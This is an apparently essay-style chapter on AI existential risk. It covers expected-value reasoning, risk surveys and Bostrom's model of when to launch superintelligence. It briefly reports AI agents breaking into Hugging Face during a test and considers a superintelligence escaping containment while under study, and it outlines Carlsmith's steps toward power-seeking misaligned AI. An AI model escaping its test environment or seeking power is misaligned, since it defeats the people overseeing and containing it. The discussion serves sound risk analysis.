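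A safety program that lowered the probability of human extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives in expectation, counting only the eight billion people alive today. At ten million dollars per life, roughly the value American regulators use, the program would be worth 80 billion dollars.

Expected-value reasoning leads to stranger conclusions when future people count. Bostrom's cautious estimate, from the previous section, was that 10²³ people could live in each century after humanity settled the nearby galaxies. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a billion billion (10⁻¹⁸) would then be worth 100,000 lives in just one of those centuries. In general, a gamble that succeeds with probability p is better than saving N people for certain whenever it could save more than N/p. A large enough future therefore outweighs any certain good, however small the probability of affecting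 it.

### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky named the problem with this result "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, and Bostrom later turned it into a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return with a fantastic reward. Pascal doesn't believe him but can't rule it out. Whatever tiny probability Pascal names, the mugger can promise a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet the better bet. Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it implies that a tiny probability of a vast good can be better than any certain good. A charity that followed such a theory would stop treating malaria for a tiny chance of a large enough good.

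Some philosophers accept fanaticism, and Hayden Wilkinson defends it in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022). One argument for it runs roughly as follows. A 99% chance of saving a million people seems better than saving a thousand for certain. If we cut the probability by another 1% of its value and again multiply the number of people by a thousand, the new gamble seems better than the previous one. After about 4,600 such steps, the probability is below 10⁻²⁰, but if every step was an improvement, the final gamble is still better than saving a thousand for certain. Anyone who disagrees has to find a step where no number of extra lives could make up for a 1% cut in the probability, or deny that a series of improvements makes things better overall.

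Others set an upper limit on value, so that each additional life counts for a little less. The mugger then cannot promise enough to make up for the tiny chance that he will deliver. But in a world already close to the limit, saving another billion people would hardly matter, which is also hard to believe.

A simpler proposal is to ignore any probability below a threshold, say one in a million. But suppose laboratories run ten million experiments, each with an independent one-in-ten-million chance of ending the world. Under this rule, they could ignore the risk of each experiment, even though together the experiments would have a 63% chance of ending the world.

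The most common reply in the debate about AI is that the risk isn't tiny. People who worry about it usually give figures of several percent, and nobody calls it fanatical to insure a house against a much smaller risk of fire. This reply works well for governments, which might lower the risk noticeably. It works less well for an individual, whose decision should depend on how much difference she can make. If a researcher's whole career lowers the probability of extinction by one in a billion, it saves eight of today's people in expectation. That is a good career, but she could probably save more people by donating to a malaria charity. AI safety could be overwhelmingly more important for her only if she counts future people, and then she is relying on a tiny probability that her work makes the difference.

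### Carlsmith's six steps

So it matters a great deal whether "several percent" is right. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith tried to derive a figure by splitting the disaster into six steps. He estimated the probability that each would happen by 2070, given that the earlier ones did:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that have advanced abilities, make plans and understand their strategic situation: 65%.
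2. People have strong incentives to build them: 80%.
3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that people would still find attractive to use: 40%.
4. Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that do more than a trillion dollars of damage: 65%.
5. This ends with nearly all of humanity permanently disempowered: 40%.
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

Multiplying them gives:

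0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Carlsmith's 5% estimate is out of date. He raised it to above 10% in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* gives only the later figure.

The method makes it easy to see where people disagree, but it doesn't make the result precise. Raising the first five estimates to 80%, 90%, 60%, 80% and 60% gives a product of almost 20%, while lowering them to 50%, 70%, 20%, 50% and 20% gives about 0.7%. None of these estimates looks unreasonable, yet one result is almost thirty times the other. Reviewers who used Carlsmith's model also reached different probabilities.

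A long chain can also bias the answer downwards, because people often hesitate to give any step a probability near 100%. Multiplying six such understated probabilities can make even a likely outcome look unlikely. The chain also covers only one kind of disaster, so an estimate of the total risk from AI has to include misuse and accidents as well.

### What researchers and forecasters say

Most figures in the public debate come without any explanation of how they were reached. The best-known surveys are by the research group AI Impacts. Katja Grace has led four of them, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the group's *FAQ: Expert Survey on Progress in AI methodology*.

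*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The survey's general question about catastrophe was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no deadline. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that 1,321 people answered it. The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

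AI Impacts asked the same question in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the survey, gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received replies from about one in ten (2,052), and analyzed 1,580 of them. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, since those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its sample. The answers also predate GPT-6 Astra and the break-in at Hugging Face.

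Medians of 5% and 10% both circulate, and each is correct for its year. Differences in the question's wording add to the confusion. In 2023, some respondents got a version that named human inability to control advanced AI as the cause, and their median was already 10%, even though a disaster with one particular cause can't be more likely than a disaster with any cause. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual gave contradictory answers, but the result suggests how strongly a vivid description can affect people's estimates.

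Opinion changed less than the rise from 5% to 10% suggests. In the 2024 edition, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10% when AI Impacts combined three versions of the question. Most people answer such questions in round numbers, so if a few more had chosen 5%, the median would probably have stayed there. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of researchers gave at least 10% in 2023. Concern probably grew, but the data don't show that it doubled. Respondents also disagree as widely as ever. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, notes that a quarter of the 2024 respondents gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more.

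Campaigners sometimes present researchers' risk estimates as if they covered only extinction. Aaron Scher of MIRI told TVW, a broadcaster in Washington state, that the median researcher sees something like a 10% chance that AI "kills us all". The question the researchers answered also covered permanent disempowerment, which people could survive.

The Forecasting Research Institute asks about narrower events and surveys superforecasters as well as experts. Superforecasters are people who have predicted political and economic events unusually well over short periods. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* summarizes the institute's 2022 tournament, in which the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 1%. The institute also asked about "catastrophe", which the economist Ezra Karger defines in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger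 on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute put a similar question to a new panel in spring 2026, specifying that AI had to be the direct cause. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg: Θα πεθάνουμε όλοι από την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη;*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, gives the results. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.1% and 0.88%. Both groups roughly doubled their figures when they assumed rapid AI progress.

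| Who answered, and when | Outcome caused by AI | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | The same | 10% |
| Experts and superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% and 0.4% |
| Experts and superforecasters, 2022 | Death of at least 10% of people by 2100 | 12% and 2% |
| Experts and superforecasters, spring 2026 | Death of at least 10% of people by 2100 | 5% and 2.4% |

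Between 2022 and 2024–2026, the researchers' figure rose and the experts' figure for mass death fell. Since the groups and questions differ, neither change is much evidence about whether the danger grew. Even the lowest figures here are not small by ordinary standards. A 0.1% chance that AI will kill a tenth of humanity by 2030 means about 800,000 expected deaths.

### Personal estimates

In September 2026, many people first heard the term "p(doom)", short for "probability of doom". After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, his colleague Evan Hubinger wrote that he thought the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50%, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within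 three years.

These figures are answers to different questions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that Irving gave no time limit in the statement it cites, and that Williams assumed no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of extinction in the next few decades at 25%. His actual statement, in 2025, was that things might go very badly, which covers more than extinction.

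Reporters also tend to hear from the most worried people. The nonprofit Palisade Research interviewed Irving and eleven other current and former laboratory employees, including Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who put the risk at no less than 10% and called that absurdly high. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade admits that it found people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and that safety teams are overrepresented. Selection can make a large difference. Before a public event on AI risk, a Harvard audience answered a slightly changed version of the AI Impacts question, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5%, three times that of the researchers in 2023.

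Kauk asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written, including the surveys. Someone who quotes a chatbot's 10% in support of the researchers' 10% may therefore be counting the same evidence twice.

### What the numbers are evidence for

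Insurers estimate a driver's chance of an accident from the records of many similar drivers, and astronomers can calculate the risk from an asteroid from its orbit. Nobody has comparable records or a tested theory for extinction by AI. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that a 10% chance within a decade did not seem unreasonable, but according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he added that "nobody knows how to estimate it". In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) describes giving such estimates as making up a number because it is tiring to keep all the considerations in mind.

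Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, think estimates of the probability of extinction make vague fears look like measurements. They argue that no validated method supports forecasts of this particular event, though they don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. They also argue that a state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that acts on a probability therefore has to be able to explain where the number came from.

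Superforecasters' good records do not solve this problem, because those records come from questions that resolved within months or a few years. More discussion does not seem to help much either. The institute brought skeptics and worried forecasters together to find out why they disagreed, and *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that neither side moved much. The gap between them was about 20 percentage points, and they expected one of the best short-term tests they could think of to narrow it by only about one point.

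The surveys still show that many people who understand the technology do not consider the danger negligible, which would be surprising if the idea were obviously nonsense. They don't show whether the risk is 5% or 10%, or that researchers agree about what to do. In the 2024 survey, 34% wanted AI development to speed up and 34% wanted it to slow down. In a different survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which Portfolio also mentions, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer freely.

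A low forecast is also weak evidence against regulation. As a reader commented under Hanania's article, some optimistic forecasters may expect governments to step in. Their estimates would then be low because they assume there will be regulation.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody should base a policy on the difference between 5% and 10%. But rejecting the numbers does not make the probability zero, and a government that does nothing is also relying on a belief that it can't verify. Governments would do best to look for measures that make sense across a wide range of probabilities. Requiring companies to report dangerous incidents, for example, could be worthwhile whether the risk is 1% or 20%. A worldwide ban on advanced AI would be much harder to justify across that range.

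### Background risk

The astronomical version of the argument also assumes that if humanity survives AI, it will survive other threats for a very long time. Thorstad, who also doubts that machine intelligence will grow explosively, questions this in a separate paper, *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023).

Suppose that every century humanity gets through is worth v, and that the risk of extinction is r in each century. Humanity gets through the first century with probability 1 − r, through the first two with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is then:

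v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

Now suppose people reduce this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and later risks stay the same. The probability of getting through this century rises by f·r. If humanity does get through, it has secured v for this century and can expect v(1 − r)/r from later ones, which adds up to v/r. The gain is therefore:

f·r × v/r = f·v

Halving this century's extinction risk adds the same value whatever the risk per century, r, because r cancels out. If the risk is 20% per century, the future is worth 4v, where v is the value of one century, and halving this century's risk raises that to 4.5v. If the risk is 1%, the future's value rises from 99v to 99.5v. The gain is 0.5v in both cases because, when the risk is higher, halving it removes more danger but protects a less valuable future. Even removing all of this century's risk would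 gain only v.

This is a serious problem for anyone who assumes both a very high risk and an enormous future, but it is no reason to ignore the risk. If v is the value of ten billion lives, cutting this century's risk by 1% (from 20% to 19.8%, say) is still worth 100 million lives.

Thorstad also considers centuries that become more valuable over time. If they are worth v, 2v, 3v and so on, the gain is f·v/r, which is five times as much as before at a risk of 20%. Settling the stars could add far more, but it takes too long. Light takes roughly fifty million years to reach the center of the Virgo Supercluster, while at a risk of 20% per century, humanity has about a one in five billion chance of lasting even ten thousand years.

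To restore the larger value, people have to assume that we live in a "time of perils", in which the risk is high now but will soon fall very low and stay there. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every later one, the future is worth 8,000v, and halving this century's risk gains 1,000v instead of 0.5v. If the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, the same reduction gains only about 135v, because humanity would probably die out in one of the other nine.

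AI is the best reason to believe in a time of perils, a dangerous period after which humanity would be much safer, but it is also a reason to doubt it. A trustworthy superintelligence might detect new diseases early and prevent nuclear war, so humanity could be much safer if it survived the arrival of AI. But a risk of 0.01% per century implies that humanity would last for about a million years on average. Expecting that requires believing that the machine would remain trustworthy throughout and that nobody would build a hostile rival. Colonies on other planets would protect people from asteroids, but a hostile superintelligence could follow them there.

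### A precautionary rule

People who distrust all these probabilities may prefer a rule that doesn't need them, such as the precautionary principle. A well-known version appears in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under this version, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Few people would disagree, partly because it leaves open the hard question of which measures are cost-effective. A stricter version forbids an activity until its supporters show that it will not cause a catastrophe.

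The strict version needs limits, because almost any activity could cause a catastrophe in some far-fetched scenario. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposes that people focus on avoiding the worst outcome only when it is realistic and unacceptable, they have no reliable probabilities, and they care little about what they could gain by taking the risk. Extinction by AI plausibly meets all of these conditions except the last. A healthy person might not care much about what AI could add to her life, but someone with a fatal disease that AI might cure probably would.

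Regulators often use numerical limits instead. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that many risk frameworks treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as "intolerable", which would normally make countermeasures mandatory. It also describes a 2026 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 272 experts put 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk above that level. But the study's definition of "catastrophe" included a million deaths or a loss of 100 billion dollars, and one bad hurricane can cause a loss that large. The result is a reason for regulation, but it provides little evidence about extinction.

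A strict precautionary rule and expected value can disagree when a small risk of extinction comes with a large benefit. Suppose a technology would certainly save 100 million people but had a one-in-10,000 chance of killing everyone. The strict rule forbids it. If we count only people alive now, expected value favors it, because the expected loss is 800,000 lives. If we add a future worth 4v, with v again at ten billion lives, the expected loss rises to nearly five million, and expected value still favors the technology. But if the future is worth 8,000v, the expected loss is about eight billion lives, and expected value forbids it too. The two approaches therefore disagree mainly if we give future generations little weight or expect humanity to die out fairly soon anyway.

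A precautionary rule and an expected-value calculation can also disagree in the other direction. If a disaster has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, a precautionary rule limited to realistic threats would let people ignore it, while someone who multiplies that probability by 10²³ lives would have to treat it as urgent. In this case the precautionary rule avoids the problem known as Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous loss determines the decision.

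The strict rule, which forbids every risk of extinction, is useless when both options carry that risk. If people refuse to build advanced AI, a pandemic that it could have stopped might later wipe out humanity. The rule would therefore forbid both building AI and not building it, whereas people could at least use expected value to compare the two risks.

The disagreement is narrower at the probabilities in the surveys. A 5% chance of extinction means an expected 400 million deaths among people alive today, so even someone who ignored future generations would need an enormous benefit to justify the risk. Such a benefit is conceivable because about 60 million people die every year, and a superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths. How soon it arrives affects how many people it could save, and may also affect how dangerous it is.

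## Whether and when superintelligence should be built

About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from old age or from illnesses that medicine cannot yet cure. Refusing to build superintelligence avoids the risk that it kills everyone, but it also means accepting deaths that superintelligence might have prevented.

Opponents often compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, in which a player risks death for little gain and could put the gun down. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that everyone will die if anyone builds it. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, replies that one could equally say everyone will die if nobody does, and he thinks risky heart surgery is a better comparison than roulette. Without an operation, the patient has a small chance of dying each day and will probably die within months. Surgery may kill her, but it could also give her many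 healthy years.

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, and he is right that not building it would not keep anyone safe for long. But a patient who dies in surgery leaves her family behind, whereas building superintelligence would be more like operating on eight billion people at once, including healthy children, with an untried method. Humanity also does not have a fatal condition, even though every individual will die. The comparison works only from the standpoint of people alive now, which Bostrom deliberately adopts.

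### Why a 97% risk can raise life expectancy

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. People alive today can expect about 40 more years on average. He supposes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. Life expectancy would then be around 1,400 years. If launching has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when:

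(1 − x) · 1400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%.

The general condition also allows for a change in how good life is:

x < 1 − (q₀ · m₁)/(q₁ · m₀)

Here m₀ is the yearly risk of death without superintelligence (1/40), and m₁ is the yearly risk after a successful launch (1/1400). The quality of a year of life is q₀ before the launch and q₁ after it. If life after the launch lasted 60 years, doubling its quality would raise the limit from 33% to 67%.

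At a risk of 97%, life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42, but this average combines a 3% chance of an extremely long life with a 97% chance of immediate death. Bostrom says the model shows only that life expectancy would rise under the given assumptions, not that such a risk is acceptable, and he does not derive a policy from it.

Bostrom notes in a footnote to the paper that the risk can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. A reader on the internet forum LessWrong pointed out that the same formula would then favor killing 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. The reader considers this plainly horrible, but thinks the original gamble is even worse for anyone who cares about future generations, because it would probably leave no survivors to have children. Bostrom replied that killing people chosen by lottery may be morally different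 from allowing a technology to progress, even if the numbers match, and that a lottery would leave its winners and losers extremely unequal. Both replies are reasonable, but they rely on moral considerations that life expectancy leaves out, and a decision to launch would have to take those into account too.

### When waiting is worth it

People don't have to choose between now and never. They can also wait while researchers make the system safer, though some of them will die in the meantime. Bostrom's timing model balances the two. Let p₀ be the risk of launching today and r the rate at which safety work reduces it. If the risk falls by 10% of its current level each year, r is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. With a launch after t years, someone alive today can expect to live for another:

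E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) · (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

The first term is the expected number of years before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of living until the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. Life expectancy is highest if people launch once the risk has fallen to:

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

If the risk is already below p*, they should launch at once. Otherwise they should wait ln(p₀/p*)/r years. The table gives the best delay for different starting risks.

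| Yearly fall in risk | Launch at a risk of | Start at 5% | Start at 20% | Start at 50% | Start at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | now | now | now | now |
| 1% | 69% | now | now | now | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | now | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Fast progress on safety shortens the wait before launching superintelligence because researchers soon finish most of the work. Very slow progress also shortens it because waiting achieves little. If safety improves by only 1% a year, people should launch at a 69% risk of killing everyone, since most of them would die before the risk fell much further.

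This result depends on a simplification that overstates the harm of delay. The model gives everyone the same 1 in 40 risk of dying each year, which would mean about 200 million deaths a year. The actual number is about 62 million, because most people are not yet old. With 10% progress a year, using today's death rate lowers the formula's threshold for launching from a risk of 19% to about 6%. The difference shrinks over a long delay, as the present population ages, but it matters for delays of a few years.

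Bostrom also tests several changes to the model. One discounts the future by 3% a year, since many people care less about distant years. At that rate, 1,400 years are worth about as much as 33 undiscounted years, and 40 are worth about 18. The highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching falls from 97% to 44%. With discounting, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, people should wait 29 years instead of launching immediately.

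A better life after the launch favors launching sooner. If each year were twice as good, there would be no reason to wait the 29 years. But a better future cannot justify every risk, because people have to survive the launch to enjoy it. With 10% safety progress a year and the same discount rate, even an infinitely good future would favor an immediate launch only if the risk were below about 34%.

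People may also value the first extra decades of life more than later ones. Few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them. Bostrom uses an estimate from health economics that the value of a lifespan rises with its length to the power of 0.74. This adjustment is mild and makes the best delays somewhat longer. Without discounting, someone with these preferences would still accept a 93% risk of immediate death for the chance to live 1,400 years instead of 40. Probably few people would, so a formula fitted to ordinary medical choices may not describe how people feel about gambles this large.

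### Fast to capability, slow to deployment

The scenarios so far assume that the risk falls at a constant rate. Bostrom thinks researchers will learn much more once they have the actual system, because they can study its behavior under controlled conditions and use it to help with the work. He therefore separates the time it takes to develop AGI from a pause between having it and deploying it widely. In one scenario, the risk falls by 70% a year for the first 0.3 years of the pause and 25% a year for the next year. Progress then slows to 5% a year for five years and 2% a year after that.

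Suppose the system is ready today and the risk of deploying it is 20%. The best pause then lasts 1.3 years, enough to cut the risk to about 10%. If the starting risk is 50%, the best pause is still 1.3 years. People would then launch at a 26% risk because further progress would be too slow to justify the deaths that would occur during a longer pause.

In the model, it is sometimes best to speed up development as well. If AGI is five years away, the risk is 20%, and safety improves by 5% a year until then, the best plan is to have the system immediately, if possible, and pause for 1.3 years. This brings the launch forward by about four and a half years compared with developing it at the normal speed, and raises the risk at launch only from 9.4% to 10.5%. Bostrom's advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach AGI quickly and then take time before launching it.

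This advice is dangerous if the pause does not happen. In the same example, a company that hurried and then launched at once because a rival was close behind would take the full 20% risk. A company in a race has strong reasons to hurry and few to pause, so it might follow only the first half of the advice. Bostrom recognizes that people cannot simply choose the date, but that makes a recommendation to speed up much riskier than it appears in the model.

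The plan also assumes that a system is harmless until people deploy it. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and most of them used an internal model that OpenAI had not released. If a superintelligence can escape while researchers are studying it, much of the danger may come before the pause has made the system any safer.

Tests could help people decide how long the pause should last. In another version of the model, nobody knows at first how dangerous the system is, and researchers test it each time they reduce the risk by another 20%. Its chance of failing a test equals its chance of causing a catastrophe. People launch early if it keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. In one scenario, testing delays the average launch from 3.9 years to about 5 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In a similar scenario with faster safety progress, testing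 brings the launch forward by two years at a slightly higher risk. Bostrom adds that tests have value only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results.

### People and values outside the model

Bostrom leaves the interests of future generations for later work. He also sets aside questions he calls "arcane", including the moral status of digital minds. Omitting future generations matters more, because counting their interests can change the best date for building superintelligence by decades even if the facts stay the same.

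If the risk from launching superintelligence starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, people in the simple timing model who count only themselves launch after about 9 years, when the risk is 19%. A LessWrong reader asked how the date would change if these people were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who comes later. They could then wait almost 20 years, and the risk would fall to about 6%. If people care mainly about the whole future of humanity, the main reason not to wait is the chance that something else destroys humanity first. If that chance is 0.1% a year, they should wait about 38 years, until the risk is below 1%.

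In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom published the analysis that favors speed and postponed the one likely to favor caution. He admires Bostrom's earlier work but thinks Bostrom's disclaimers let him avoid responsibility for a reckless conclusion. He also complains that Bostrom says nothing about whether people would consent to the risk.

Bostrom answered similar criticism in the LessWrong comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He thinks the person-affecting view may be part of a more complex ethical view, so its implications are worth working out, but he would not defend it as the whole truth about ethics. One critic objected that earlier generations who reasoned this way might have gambled humanity's existence on very slim hopes of immortality. Bostrom replied that voters and governments usually take an even narrower view, since they care relatively little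 about living people in other countries.

Evidence on how much people care about future generations is mixed. States plan to keep nuclear waste contained for hundreds of years, which would make little sense if only living people mattered. But birth rates are falling, and a study by Schubert and colleagues found that people asked in the most straightforward way did not consider extinction uniquely bad. This suggests that many people would give up less for distant descendants than Bostrom's earlier work implied they should, though it does not show that most would be indifferent to the end of humanity.

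People alive today also value things other than a long and pleasant life. Critics on LessWrong mention wanting their children to be happy, wanting to live in a world they understand and wanting the world not to end. Bostrom says AI could help people understand the world, and that concern for children favors a later launch while concern for aging parents favors an earlier one, so the two may roughly cancel out. This addresses love for living relatives, but extending people's lives cannot satisfy someone's wish for the world to continue after her death. Häggström expects that most people would reject even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He cites no survey, but his guess seems closer to ordinary attitudes than the 93% above.

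The benefits and risks would also differ from person to person. On the simple timing model, with 10% safety progress a year, someone who can expect ten more years of life should favor a launch once the risk falls to 48%, while someone who can expect sixty should wait until it falls to 13%. Bostrom points out that old, sick and poor people have less to lose, so giving extra weight to the worst off favors an earlier launch. Someone who thinks seventy years make a full life would conclude the opposite, because a failed launch would deprive the young of years that the old have already had. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks old age seems to have less value mainly because it now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove.

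His argument for helping the worst off assumes they would receive the treatment. If only one person in ten received it, average life expectancy would still rise at any risk below 77%, but the other nine would risk death without benefiting. The model also treats death as the worst result. Some LessWrong readers fear that whoever controlled a superintelligence could keep everyone else in permanent servitude, which could be worse than dying.

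Critics also worry about how people will use the paper. Häggström says the thought of policymakers reading it gives him nightmares, and he fears it will encourage Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to go faster. A critic on LessWrong predicted that people would quote the surgery comparison and ignore the limits of the calculation. Bostrom admitted this was plausible, but added that the same was true of much of his other work. He repeats in the conclusion that he takes the standpoint of people alive now, but the sentence that calls surgery the appropriate comparison doesn't include that condition, so it is easy to quote on its own.

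### A permanent ban

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to prevent anyone from building superintelligence. As Bostrom describes their proposal, an indefinite worldwide treaty would ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it and research into better AI algorithms. They do not seem to oppose superintelligence forever, since they suggest that genetically engineered geniuses could help humanity build it safely, presumably after a very long delay.

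Covering chips and algorithms makes the ban harsh, but it addresses a problem with narrower measures. If governments stopped companies from training large models but allowed everything else, chips and algorithms would keep improving. When the pause ended, companies could jump suddenly to far more powerful systems. In the worst case, ordinary computers would become powerful enough to run dangerous AI, and nobody could still enforce the ban.

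But a broader ban gives states more to monitor, and a large data center is easier to find than a few researchers with a new idea. Bostrom fears that strict enforcement could lead towards a global totalitarian system, while weak enforcement would leave development to secret programs and the least cooperative states. An exemption for national security might move development into the military, with less public oversight and perhaps less competent safety research.

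A ban might also last much longer than it should. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to getting into cold water, which a swimmer can always put off for another minute. If the people in charge are neither very old nor very sick, they may always have a personal reason to wait a little longer. Competition would normally limit such delays, but a successful global ban would remove that competition.

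The number of additional deaths from a ban on superintelligence depends on what superintelligence would have done. About 620 million people die in ten years. If superintelligence had an 80% chance of success and could have saved all of them, a ten-year ban would result in about 500 million additional expected deaths. If the chance of success were 1%, the ban would result in about 6 million, compared with nearly eight billion expected deaths from launching. But a ban that ended with the danger unchanged would only postpone the deaths from launching, so its supporters have to explain how people would use the time to make superintelligence safer, or defend never building it.

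Bostrom and the supporters of a ban disagree less about values than it seems. In his simplest timing model, a long delay is also best under assumptions as pessimistic as theirs. If the risk starts at 99% and falls by 1% a year, the best delay is about 35 years, or 97 years with a 3% discount rate. If the risk stays at 99%, it is best never to launch. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore defend a very long ban even to someone who cares only about people alive today, if they can show that the danger is as extreme as they believe.

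### A conditional pause

Governments or companies could agree to a conditional pause, a middle option between racing ahead and an indefinite ban. They would stop development when AI reaches a specified level of danger and continue only when it meets specified safety standards. This would still allow for the possible benefits, and the length of the pause would depend on what researchers discover.

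The least intrusive version of a pause needs no government. Bostrom imagines the leading company using its lead to take extra precautions. The pause ends when a rival catches up, so it is unlikely to become permanent. But he estimates that any lead is now only a few months. On his optimistic schedule, in which the risk initially falls at a rate of 70% a year, three months would cut it by about a quarter. That would be worthwhile, but a system that started with a 20% risk would still have a 15% risk.

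If American and Chinese projects were nearly level, both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed time and let inspectors check that their biggest AI centers were idle. This would require much less surveillance than a permanent ban, though each country would still have to trust that the other was not training a system elsewhere. A government could also allow development only if a system met a safety standard. Bostrom thinks this might be better in theory than an outright ban, but that sensible criteria could be hard to define precisely enough.

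A pause is also difficult to time. If governments pause development too early and nothing bad happens, people may refuse to pause again when it matters. Bostrom therefore prefers a pause at the last stage, when researchers can test the real system. His argument is convincing if they can contain that system. Otherwise, the pause has to begin with a weaker one, even though they will learn less from it.

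### Facts that could settle the choice

The best policy depends heavily on the rate of safety progress, which depends partly on whether methods that work on one generation of AI still work on the next. If they usually fail, decades of work on weaker systems may achieve little, and people would have to choose between studying a dangerous system and not building it at all. If they usually work, an early pause could make later systems much safer. Researchers can already gather evidence on this by applying their existing methods to each new model before adapting them.

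Bostrom accepts that effective treatments against aging would favor a much later launch, because people could wait without dying. In his scenario with an immediate 1.3-year pause at a starting risk of 50%, reducing death rates to the level expected after a successful launch extends the pause to 6.3 years. At a starting risk of 80%, the pause grows from 6.3 years to 18. He does not estimate how likely such treatments are without superintelligence, so the comparison between a quick launch and a long delay is incomplete. Less powerful AI might provide some of the same cures at a much lower risk.

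The case for a ban or a long pause also depends on whether states can detect secret training and would lift the restrictions once it was safe to do so. The case for moving quickly depends on whether companies would stop when they had a dangerous system, and whether that system would stay contained while they studied it. If companies would not stop, or the system would not stay contained, they should not rush to build superintelligence in the hope of making it safe afterwards.

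Better evidence would narrow the disagreement but not remove it. Even if everyone agreed that the risk was 10% and falling slowly, a dying patient and the parent of a healthy child could reasonably want superintelligence built at different times. They may also be unable to agree on the risk, because the tests in Bostrom's model can identify a clearly terrible system but usually cannot distinguish a 10% risk of killing everyone from a 20% risk, a difference of 800 million expected deaths.

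## Who may impose the risk on everyone else

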